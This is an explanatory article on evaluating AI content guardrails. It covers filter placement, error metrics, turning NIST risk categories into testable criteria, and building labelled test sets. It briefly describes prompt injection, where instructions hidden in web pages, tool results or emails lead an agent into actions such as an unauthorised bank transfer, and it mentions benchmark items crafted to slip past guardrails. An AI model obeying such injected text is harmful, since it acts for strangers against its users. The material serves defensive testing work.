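# Evaluating AI Guardrails Against Safety Risk Categories

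## What guardrails do and how their errors are counted

An AI guardrail is a component outside an AI system's main model that checks inputs, outputs or actions against a policy and can intervene when one violates it. The main model is usually a large language model (LLM), which answers questions, writes text or, when it runs as an "agent", operates other software. Developers train the LLM to refuse harmful requests, but that training does not always work, so many also add guardrails. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this layering "defense in depth". Guardrails work on live traffic. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes IBM's guardrail product, compares them to a firewall and distinguishes them from vulnerability scanners, which simulate attacks on a model offline.

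Evaluating a guardrail means measuring how much policy-violating use it catches and how much ordinary use it interferes with. The policy needs to list what it forbids, and some organisations take their list from a published risk framework, such as the voluntary ones from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Where a guardrail sits

Most guardrails check either the user's message before it reaches the LLM (input filtering) or the LLM's answer before it reaches the user (output filtering). Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for a guard model (a guardrail that is itself a trained classifier or language model), describes the tradeoff. An input filter catches unsafe content before the LLM responds. An output filter lets the LLM try to answer an unsafe prompt safely and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some internal tests, Meta found that input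 filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the refusal rate more. Meta gives no figures and warns developers that their experience may vary.

The position also changes what counts as harmful. *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) has two versions of each rule. A user's message must not contain or seek forbidden content, while a chatbot's reply must not generate it. In an example from NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), a user asks in Hindi for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence, and the LLM declines and suggests pepper spray or a class. The correct verdict is "unsafe" for the user's message and "safe" for the reply, so a test set with one label per conversation cannot score both positions. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content.

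Agents give guardrails more to check because they act through tool calls, which are structured commands that make other software search a database, send an email or run code. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four intervention points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The tool's response needs a check because it may contain a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page.

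Checking a tool call requires more context than checking a sentence. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) frames the task as judging one proposed call before it runs, given the user's request, earlier calls and their results, and the tool's description if there is one. It sorts unsafe calls by cause (a malicious user or a prompt injection) and by form (a harmful tool, or a benign tool with risky arguments). For example, a bank transfer through an ordinary payment tool may look fine on its own but be theft because the instruction came from a stranger's email.

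A developer can easily leave one of these positions unchecked by accident. In Microsoft's example, a developer checks a model's inputs and outputs for violence, then gives the agent built on that model its own guardrail, which also checks only input and output for violence. The agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's, and nothing scans the tool calls or tool responses for violence. OpenAI's service covers the arguments of tool calls and the outputs of tools, but not tool names, descriptions or schemas. A guardrail's score therefore applies to one position in one configuration, and only testing can show whether it holds for others.

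### Guard models, hosted services and toolkits

Developers download and run guard models such as Llama Guard 4 themselves. Llama Guard 4 reads a prompt or a response and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the categories violated. Hosted moderation services do similar work on the vendor's servers. OpenAI's returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so the same input may score differently over time, and it tells developers that policies built on these scores may need recalibration.

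Configurable toolkits combine several checks, which can be plain rules or guard models. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes five kinds of "rail" in its NeMo Guardrails library, which apply to input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and output. IBM's OneShield uses classifiers that assign text to a category, extractors that pick out items such as personal data, and comparison detectors that match text against copyrighted, proprietary or verified sources. A policy manager then decides how to act on the findings, for instance by masking a name or issuing a warning. The detectors run in parallel, so detection takes no longer than the slowest of them. A toolkit has no single error rate, because its errors depend on which checks a developer has switched on.

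Guardrails also differ in what they look for. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists fourteen guard models. Their category schemes range from a yes or no to 23 named categories, and a few models let the user supply the policy.

| Guardrail | Categories | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Thirteen hazards based on a taxonomy from the industry body MLCommons, including defamation and elections, plus abuse of code interpreters |
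| ShieldGemma | 4 | Sexual content, dangerous content, harassment, hate; the team defines violence and obscenity too but reports no results for them |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 23 | Includes profanity, manipulation, malware and "Immoral/Unethical"; the developer can change the list in the prompt |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | Six families (harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content, violence) with subdivisions |
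| Microsoft's content filter | 4 | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each graded safe, low, medium or high |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | None fixed | Whatever policy the developer writes |

The severity grades in the table come from Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels*.

One broad category can cover as much as several narrow ones, so a longer list does not make a filter stricter. But differences between lists do affect product comparisons. Nemotron's list includes profanity and Llama Guard 4's does not, so both follow their own policies when Nemotron flags a message whose only problem is profanity and Llama Guard 4 passes it. On a test set that labels profanity as harmful, however, Llama Guard 4's result counts as a miss. Meta declines to publish comparisons with competing models because their policies typically do not match the one it trained on.

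A conventional classifier infers a policy from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the developer's written policy along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies. A gaming forum could therefore screen for posts about cheating without first collecting examples. Evaluators of gpt-oss-safeguard are testing the wording of the policy as well as the model. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

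### Counting the errors

Evaluators run a guardrail on items already labelled harmful or harmless, according to whether they break the policy under test. The treatment of borderline items can change the count considerably. Mou and colleagues labelled 731 agent steps from one dataset, with 206 marked safe, 210 unsafe and 315 "controversial". Under their strict scoring, which treats controversial steps as unsafe, 72% of the steps are harmful. If controversial steps are counted as safe, the figure is 29%.

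Once every item has a label, the results fall into four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. A harmful item that the guardrail flags is a true positive, and one that it passes is a false negative. A harmless item that it flags is a false positive, and one that it passes is a true negative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and that a guardrail flags 80 of those and 45 of the harmless ones:

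| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags: 80 / 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 / 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 / 125, or 64%. F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

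F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5% here. This figure is misleadingly high, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 90%.

The base rate is the share of harmful items in the traffic or test set, 10% in this example. Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the matrix, so they don't change with the mix of harmful and harmless items, provided that the kinds of items within each row stay the same. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they do change with the mix. If the same guardrail keeps its 80% recall and 5% false positive rate but only 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, it flags 80 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones, and precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. If half the messages were harmful, precision would be 94% and F1 0.86. Published F1 scores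 often come from test sets near the upper end of this range of base rates. In ShieldGemma's own test data, 2,671 of the 4,500 items are benign, which leaves about 41% harmful, whereas the team describes harmful examples in real interaction data as scarce.

Most guard models can produce a score as well as a verdict, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score becomes a flag. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for an earlier Meta model, explains one way to get the score: take the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token (word fragment) of its answer. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text breaks a rule, and the team compares the probabilities of those two tokens. At the settings they used in their tests, the formula reduces to

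score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2 yields a score of 0.75.

Lowering the threshold flags more messages, both harmful and harmless. In the worked example, a lower threshold might catch 90 of the harmful messages but also flag 135 harmless ones. Recall rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 15%, while precision falls to 40%. Each pair of recall and false positive rate is an operating point, and the better choice depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. F1 cannot determine that choice because it gives precision and recall a fixed weighting.

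A product's threshold setting can be confusing or give users only partial control. In Microsoft's filter, the setting is a severity level, and choosing "low" flags the most content because it catches low severity and everything above. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation* describes a wrapper that rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold set by the user. Raising that threshold therefore cannot remove false alarms caused by OpenAI's own flags.

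### Testing the guardrail and testing the system

All of these measures describe the guardrail alone, but users interact with the whole system, in which the LLM may refuse a request that the filter missed. If the LLM in the example refuses 15 of the 20 harmful messages that got past the filter, 5 of the 100 harmful requests succeed. With a more compliant LLM behind the same guardrail, as many as 20 succeed. An evaluator cannot calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the two published failure rates, because the same oddly worded request may well get past both components. The LLM may also add to the errors on harmless messages by refusing some of the 855 that the filter let through.

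An LLM can handle a large share of policy violations without guardrails, as one vendor's figures show. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test of a company-information chatbot on 215 interactions that NVIDIA created. With checks for content safety, jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules) and off-topic requests, the system scored 98.9% on what NVIDIA labels policy violations detected. With no guardrails, it scored 75%. That configuration had no filter to detect anything, so the 75% must come from the LLM and its instructions. The guardrails account for the remaining 24 points, but none of these numbers is a guardrail's recall.

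Some software keeps the two tests separate by design. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents one endpoint (an address to which a program sends requests) that runs only the guardrail checks, without generating a response, and another that runs the input checks, the LLM and the output checks in sequence. Mou and colleagues also ran both kinds of test. They scored guard models on labelled tool calls using accuracy, F1 and recall, then measured how often attacks on guarded agents succeeded and how often the agents still finished their legitimate tasks. A system test needs a run without any guardrail as its baseline. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports 1,600 runs of the same agent scenarios under each of four conditions: no guardrail, a check on text only, a check on each tool call before it executes, and that tool-call check plus a repair of the agent's plan.

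The two kinds of score are easiest to confuse when the guard model is itself an LLM. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model, used as a chatbot, avoids unsafe replies in 96% to 100% of cases on a standard set of forbidden requests, though OpenAI advises against using it that way. Only its score as a classifier is relevant to its work as a filter, and that score is 46.3% on a hard test that counts an item as correct only if the model judges it correctly under every one of several policies.

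An evaluation follows a fixed order. The evaluator first turns the categories of a risk framework into criteria that a guardrail can fail, each with a category, a population of inputs, a measure, a limit and a confidence level. The evaluator then builds a test set with harmful and harmless items for every criterion and labels that fit the position under test. All the candidate guardrails are run on the same items under the same rules, and the evaluator audits the scores for faults in the labels, the data and the arithmetic. Next, the evaluator tries the guardrails on new prompts, deliberate attacks and agent tasks to see whether the scores hold up, and measures them on live traffic, where the base rate of harmful items is usually far lower. The evaluator chooses a guardrail and its threshold last, when each candidate's errors can be weighed by their consequences.

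## Turning a risk framework into criteria a test can fail

A risk framework lists things that can go wrong. A test also needs a rule for labelling each item, a quantity to measure and a threshold that a guardrail can fail to meet. NIST, the US government agency for measurement and technical standards, has published two documents that list risks, but the evaluator has to supply most of the rules, quantities and thresholds.

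### What NIST provides

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three functions. Map establishes where a system will operate and what could go wrong there, Measure assesses those risks, and Manage prioritises and addresses them.

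NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system works reliably for its intended use, is safe, withstands attacks and mishaps, is transparent enough for someone to be held accountable for it, produces results that people can understand, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. None of these works as a test for a filter. For example, NIST follows an international standard in defining a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. An evaluator cannot tell from this definition which chat messages a filter should have flagged. NIST comes closest to test design in its discussion of accuracy, where it recommends considering false positive and false negative rates (the false negative rate is one minus recall) and using realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

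The second document applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has the subtitle "Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile" and the number NIST AI 600-1. It defines twelve risks, each in a sentence or two with a longer discussion, and then gives a catalogue of suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Several of the actions concern guardrails or the tests for them:

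| Action | What NIST suggests | What the evaluator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance and review them when deciding whether to deploy | The thresholds |
| MG-3.2-005 | Install filters against inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal or violent content, using rules or machine-learning models | What counts as each, and how often the filter may err |
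| MS-2.5-006 | Review safety and security guardrails regularly, especially in novel circumstances | What the review measures |
| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions given to annotators | The instructions |
| MS-2.11-001 | Use benchmarks that suit the use case to quantify bias and hateful content, and document their limitations | Which benchmark, and what score is good enough |

The benchmarks in the last row measure the output of the whole system, so a good result on them isn't evidence of a guardrail's recall. NIST's action on content filters doesn't include error rates. NIST suggests measuring false positives and false negatives in another action, MS-2.7-005, which covers tools that authenticate content, such as watermarks.

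### What NIST leaves open, and why

Neither document supplies a labelled test set, a required measure for guardrails or a numerical limit. NIST left these out on purpose. In version 1.0 of the framework, it leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment and declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, which is the risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Two later NIST documents, AI 800-2 and AI 800-3, cover how to run evaluations and analyse their results, but not how good a guardrail has to be.

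NIST gives several reasons. It wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and acceptable risk depends on the application and changes over time. A security firm may want its chatbot to discuss malware in detail, for example, while a homework helper has little reason to. NIST tells organisations to follow any limit set by law or industry rules, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exists. It also notes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that a metric can be oversimplified or gamed.

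Critics of voluntary frameworks reply that an organisation setting its own limit can pick one its product already meets. NIST partly concedes this, writing that use of the framework alone will not provide the appropriate incentives. It adds that a risk management framework may not be easy to apply where people cannot yet settle on a risk tolerance.

The critics are right about incentives, but that does not mean NIST should publish one pass mark for every guardrail, because the security firm and the homework helper need different ones. Even a binding rule may not specify a number. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying what that level is. A partial remedy is for an organisation to set its limits, and preferably publish them, before anyone sees a score. Outsiders can then check whether the limits changed, though they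 may still think them too lax.

### Which of the twelve risks a filter test can cover

A content filter gives a verdict on a piece of text, an image or a tool call. An evaluator can therefore test it on a risk only if a person looking at the same material could judge whether the risk is present. Applying that rule to NIST's twelve risks gives the following sorting, which is an evaluator's judgment and not NIST's:

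| NIST risk | Testable? | What a filter test can cover | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Yes | Requests for weapons information, and answers that give it | Whether the information would really help an attacker |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Yes | Threats, incitement, hate, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Later effects, such as violence that the content inspires |
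| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Yes | Requests for abusive images, and the images themselves if the filter reads images | How far the images spread |
| Confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods) | In part | Answers that contradict a document supplied with the question | False claims with nothing to check them against |
| Data Privacy | In part | Personal data in a message or reply | Whether the developer was entitled to train on personal data |
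| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | In part | Stereotyping or demeaning text | Worse service for some groups or languages |
| Information Integrity | In part | Requests for propaganda or impersonation | Damage to public trust |
| Information Security | In part | Requests for malware, and prompt injections | Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with its training data |
| Intellectual Property | In part | Output that matches known protected text | Whether the use is lawful |
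| Environmental Impacts | No | Nothing | Energy use and emissions |
| Human-AI Configuration | No | Very little | Over-reliance on AI and emotional entanglement with it |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | No | Nothing | Poor vetting of suppliers and data |

Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, a filter could flag replies in which a chatbot claims to be human, so Human-AI Configuration might belong under "in part". But over-reliance usually develops over many conversations and isn't visible in any single message.

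Some data privacy risks are easier to turn into test criteria than others. NIST suggests detecting personal data in generated output, and an evaluator can test for that by planting names, addresses and account numbers in sample replies. The evaluator needs context to label these replies, since a company's helpline number and a private person's mobile number look alike. NIST also warns that a model can infer sensitive facts about someone by combining information from separate sources. A filter that reads one reply at a time may miss this because no single reply looks wrong.

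Harmful bias includes both demeaning content and disparities between groups. A labeller can recognise a demeaning sentence on its own, but finding a disparity requires comparing many outputs. An evaluator can also test the guardrail itself for disparities, for example by checking whether it flags harmless messages more often when they are written in a particular dialect.

The three risks marked "yes" also have complications. Labelling weapons information requires specialists, and NIST suggests involving national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks. NIST's short definition of obscene and abusive content concerns imagery, so a test of sexually explicit stories would go beyond it. The evaluator may still want such a test, but should identify it as an addition.

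NIST also offers an optional grouping of risks into technical risks, misuse by people, and risks to society or ecosystems. It sorts risks by where they come from, which does not help much in deciding what a filter can detect. Data privacy appears in all three groups.

For risks that a filter test cannot measure, NIST suggests recording what an organisation has not measured and why. A test report should therefore list its untested risks next to its scores. No filter test could show that a vendor's filter "covers all twelve NIST risks". Harsh and colleagues' comparison of fourteen guard models uses a different list, with eight "NIST safety categories".

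### One category, from definition to criterion

Suppose a publisher runs a writing assistant for pupils aged 13 to 18 and wants a filter that checks their messages before they reach the LLM. The publisher starts with the risk that NIST calls Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content. NIST's short definition begins with "Eased production of and access to violent, inciting, radicalizing, or threatening content". It also covers recommendations to carry out self-harm or illegal activities, and difficulty controlling public exposure to hateful, disparaging or stereotyping content.

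Labellers cannot apply this definition to a message as it stands, because "eased production" describes a technology's effect on the world rather than a property of the message. The publisher therefore rewrites the definition so that a message is harmful if it contains such content or asks the assistant to produce it.

The definition also covers too much for one score. A filter might catch nearly all hate speech and miss half of the messages that encourage self-harm, and a combined score could hide the difference. The publisher splits the category into four criteria (violence, self-harm, illegal activity and hate) and begins with violence.

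**Inclusion rules.** A message is harmful under the violence criterion if it does any of the following, or asks the assistant for text that does:

- threatens a real person or group with violence
- urges people to commit violence
- tries to win people over to a violent movement
- praises a real act of violence or the person who committed it

The last rule comes from NIST's longer discussion of the category, which mentions content that glorifies violence. The short definition does not.

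The criterion excludes fiction with no real target, news and historical analysis, accounts of violence the writer has suffered or witnessed, and figures of speech. Requests for weapon-making instructions fall under the illegal activity or CBRN criterion instead, so each item counts only once.

Labellers will still disagree about some messages, so the publisher settles the likely disputes in advance:

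| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a kidnapper's ransom note for a short story | Harmless | It has no real target |
| Asks for the same note addressed to a named classmate, "as a joke" | Harmful | The classmate could receive it as a threat, whatever the pupil intends |
| Pastes in a threat the pupil has received and asks what to do | Harmless | The pupil is asking for help |
| Asks for a summary of an extremist manifesto for a history essay | Harmless | It asks for analysis |
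| Asks for the manifesto in a form more convincing to teenagers | Harmful | It asks for material that could radicalise |
| Says "my brother will kill me if I lose his bike" | Harmless | It is a figure of speech |

Another publisher could reasonably flag the pasted threat so that a member of staff can step in, and then "flagged" would mean "passed to a person" instead of "blocked". The rules have to fit what happens after a flag. In its discussion of this category, NIST cites studies in which users in distress reacted badly to unhelpful chatbot replies, which is a reason for the publisher not to block that message outright.

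**Population.** The criterion applies to English messages typed by pupils of this age, including slang and spelling mistakes. For recall, the population is every such message that meets the violence rules. For the false positive rate, it is ordinary pupil messages that do not meet them, in roughly the proportions in which pupils write them. Most of these will have nothing to do with violence, so a filter could have a low false positive rate even if it blocked every message about the First World War. The publisher may therefore want a separate limit on the false positive rate for harmless messages that mention violence.

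The publisher sets a recall floor of 90% and a false positive ceiling of 2%. Neither number comes from NIST. The ceiling might be based on staffing. If pupils send 10,000 messages a day and almost all are harmless, a 2% false positive rate produces about 200 false alarms a day, which may be as many as the staff can review. The floor depends on how much harm a missed message could do and whether the LLM is likely to refuse it anyway.

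A filter that catches 181 of 200 harmful messages has a measured recall of 90.5%, but its true recall across the whole population of harmful messages could easily be below 90%. The publisher asks for 95% confidence, which here means that a filter whose true recall is only 90% should have at most a 5% chance of passing.

Such a filter misses each harmful message with probability 0.1. If the test has n harmful messages, drawn independently from the population, the probability that the filter misses m or fewer is

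P(misses ≤ m) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to m

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages out of n. With 200 harmful messages, this probability is 3.2% for m = 12 and 5.7% for m = 13. The filter may therefore miss at most 12, which means that it needs a measured recall of at least 94%. The same calculation for 1,000 harmless messages and a 2% ceiling allows at most 12 false alarms, a measured rate of 1.2%.

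Small test sets make the standard much harder to meet. With 28 harmful messages, a filter could catch every one and still fail, because a filter with 90% recall would catch them all 5.2% of the time. Good filters can also fail by chance. A filter with a true recall of 94% passes the 200-message test only a little more than half the time, while one with 97% recall almost always passes. The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, so it doesn't apply to fifty rewordings of a single threat.

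The finished criterion reads:

> On English messages from pupils aged 13 to 18, the filter flags at least 90% of those that fall under the violence rules and at most 2% of ordinary messages that do not, each with 95% confidence.

Very little of it belongs to NIST:

| Part of the criterion | Who chose it |
|---|---|
| Name and short definition of the category | NIST |
| Split into four criteria | The evaluator |
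| Inclusion rules | The evaluator, using NIST's wording |
| Exclusion rules and borderline rulings | The evaluator |
| Population | The evaluator, following NIST's advice to test under the expected conditions of use |
| Measures | The evaluator; NIST mentions false positive and false negative rates as examples |
| Recall floor and false positive ceiling | The evaluator; NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds |
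| Confidence level | The evaluator |

If a filter passes, the publisher can truthfully write that it met the publisher's own limits on one part of a NIST risk category. "NIST-aligned" is vaguer, and "meets NIST standards" would be false because NIST has set no standard for the filter. A reader who sees such a claim can ask for the labelling rules, the limits, and the date the publisher fixed them.

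### Crosswalks to other lists

Organisations often have to follow several lists of risk categories, and many guard models use categories from yet another. A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories in one list to those in another, so an evaluator can reuse a test set or compare results. Three other lists often appear alongside NIST's.

MLCommons, the industry body whose taxonomy Llama Guard 4 follows, lists twelve hazards in version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark. The hazards describe the content of prompts and replies, which makes them the closest match to what a filter checks. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications that use LLMs, most of which are weaknesses in the application itself. The EU AI Act mainly sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans some practices and regulates high-risk uses, such as screening job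 applicants.

| NIST risk | MLCommons hazards | OWASP risks (2025 edition) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, hate, suicide and self-harm | None | No matching category; the ban on harmful manipulation overlaps slightly |
| Data Privacy | Privacy | Sensitive information disclosure | Ban on untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases |
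| Information Security | Hacking, which falls under non-violent crimes | Prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and several others | Cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems |
| Confabulation | Specialised advice, in part | Misinformation | Accuracy duty for high-risk systems |

Almost no cell in this table is an exact match, and the mismatches cause several kinds of error, including one that comes from pooling results. Suppose the publisher skips the split into four criteria and scores NIST's violent and hateful category on a test set with MLCommons labels. The set has 100 items each for violent crimes, non-violent crimes and hate, and 20 for suicide and self-harm. A filter that catches 95% of each large group but only half of the suicide and self-harm items catches 295 of the 320 items, or 92%, which clears a 90% floor. Reporting the four results separately would show the failure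 on suicide and self-harm.

A category in one list can also span several in another. The MLCommons category of non-violent crimes includes both fraud and hacking. In NIST's list, hacking belongs under Information Security, while a request for help with fraud fits better under illegal activities. If a vendor publishes only one score for non-violent crimes, readers need the verdicts on individual items to work out how much of it belongs to each NIST risk.

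Gaps between the NIST and MLCommons categories are harder to notice. NIST's definition includes stereotyping content, but the MLCommons hate category centres on demeaning or dehumanising people for characteristics such as race or religion. A test set assembled through the crosswalk may therefore contain few or no mild stereotypes, and a filter that missed them all would lose few or no marks. MLCommons also has a defamation category, which has no obvious place among NIST's twelve risks.

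Matches with the EU AI Act are even weaker, because the same text can come from a lawful system or an unlawful one. For example, the Act bans most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, but "this employee seems anxious" could come from such a system or from a novelist's writing assistant. So a content filter's recall is poor evidence of compliance with that part of the Act.

An evaluator can measure how well two categories match by labelling a sample of items under both lists. Suppose 200 items fall under an MLCommons hazard and 150 of them also meet the evaluator's rules for a NIST risk, while 30 items outside the hazard meet the NIST rules too. A quarter of the hazard's items (50 of 200) are then irrelevant to the NIST criterion, and a test set built only from the hazard would miss a sixth of the items that meet the criterion (30 of 180). When the mismatch is this large, relabelling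 the items is safer than translating the scores. Some evaluators avoid the translation by starting from policies that organisations have already written, as the GuardSet-X benchmark does.

### Where the frameworks stand in December 2026

The documents behind these criteria are changing. NIST (2026) announced on 9 December that it had drafted an "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" to succeed version 1.0 and is seeking public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI". The new name does not imply that the framework applies only to systems more capable than people.

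The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its main framework, according to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The instruction does not mention the Generative AI Profile, although the Profile's Information Integrity risk includes misinformation. If NIST removed the term, a criterion with its own labelling rules would need only an updated citation, but one that says merely "misinformation, as defined by NIST" might lose its definition. Evaluators should therefore cite the version and date of the document they used and keep a copy of the wording.

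On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave US bank examiners a framework. OCC (2026) describes sixteen components of risk management, including testing, and suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a bank might set a higher recall floor for the guardrail on the payment agent, however simple that agent is.

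But the OCC sets no minimum standard either. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An international best-practice document of July 2026 excludes the testing of safeguards from its scope. For now, evaluators have to set the limits themselves.

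## Building the test set

To test a filter against the violence criterion, the publisher needs correctly labeled messages, including some that break the rules and some that don't. An evaluator can reuse public datasets, generate messages from the written rules, or sample real traffic. Public datasets are easy to obtain, but their labels follow someone else's policy. Generated messages can match the evaluator's policy, but they may not read like anything a pupil would type. Real traffic contains the slang and spelling mistakes pupils use, but harmful messages are rare in it and someone has to find them.

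### Reusing public datasets

GuardBench, a benchmark that Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published in 2024, pools 40 existing safety datasets, which gives it more variety than one team could easily write. But the datasets define harm in different ways and GuardBench has no shared taxonomy to reconcile them, so its overall score averages results under many different policies. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a guard model of the same name, likewise reports that datasets and models define their categories so incompatibly that detailed comparison by category is unreliable.

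An evaluator can fix this by relabelling every item under one list of categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine public datasets under 15 categories. Three LLMs from different companies labelled each item, and the team accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The LLMs agreed on 20,133 items (62%), and human annotators who had passed an exam labelled the other 12,327. Using LLMs this way saves a great deal of human work, but any mistake that all three make goes straight into the benchmark.

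*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a study in which people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, one of the nine datasets that Mo and colleagues used. The new labels matched the old ones on 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The annotators may have applied a different standard, so the mismatch doesn't prove the original labels wrong. Still, a filter that perfectly reproduced either set of labels would be only 72.5% accurate on the other.

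For some items, the correct label can't be recovered from the supplied material. PolicyGuardBench, also among the nine, pairs written policies with records of what an agent did. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that in 4,640 of 12,000 rows, the supplied material settles whether the agent complied and the answer agrees with the label. In 207 other rows, the visible evidence contradicted the label, and 49 rows belonged to groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, which no guardrail can get entirely right.

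An evaluator who reuses a dataset should remove duplicates, check that each label follows from the input the guardrail will receive, and relabel at least a sample under the criterion's rules. Evaluators also keep held-out sets because guardrail developers may have trained on public items.

### Generating items from written rules

GuardSet-X derives its test items from policies that organisations have published. Kang, Chen and colleagues describe the method in *GUARDSET-X* (2025), and the benchmark also appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *PolyGuard* (2025). It covers eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The team built it in five steps.

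1. **Collect policies.** A software agent searched for policy pages and read them section by section. The team ended up with more than 150 documents, including the rules of social media platforms, guidance from state bar associations and the EU AI Act.
2. **Extract rules.** An LLM listed every act that a document prohibits, split compound rules into single ones, merged duplicates and grouped the results. This produced over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories.
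3. **Write violations.** For each rule, an LLM with little or no safety training wrote examples that break it, some blatantly and some subtly.
4. **Write harmless counterparts.** In social media, human resources and education, an LLM rewrote each violation with as few changes as possible, so that its purpose became protective, educational or satirical. In finance, law and general regulation, it wrote the harmless requests separately.
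5. **Vary the items.** The team turned them into statements, questions, instructions and conversations, and added text to some harmful ones to trick guardrails into passing them.

The rewriting in step 4 turns a harmful message into a harmless "twin". In an invented example, the harmful message is "Write a post telling my followers to go to his house and make him pay", and the twin is "Write a post telling my followers not to go to his house and make him pay". The two share almost every word, so a filter that reacts to vocabulary will flag both or pass both. An evaluator can count the pairs in which the filter gets both messages right, which is a stricter test than recall or the false positive rate alone.

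Kang and colleagues ran 19 guardrails on the benchmark in their default configurations. These are some of the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

| Guardrail | Social media (messaging) | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 37.0 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
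| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

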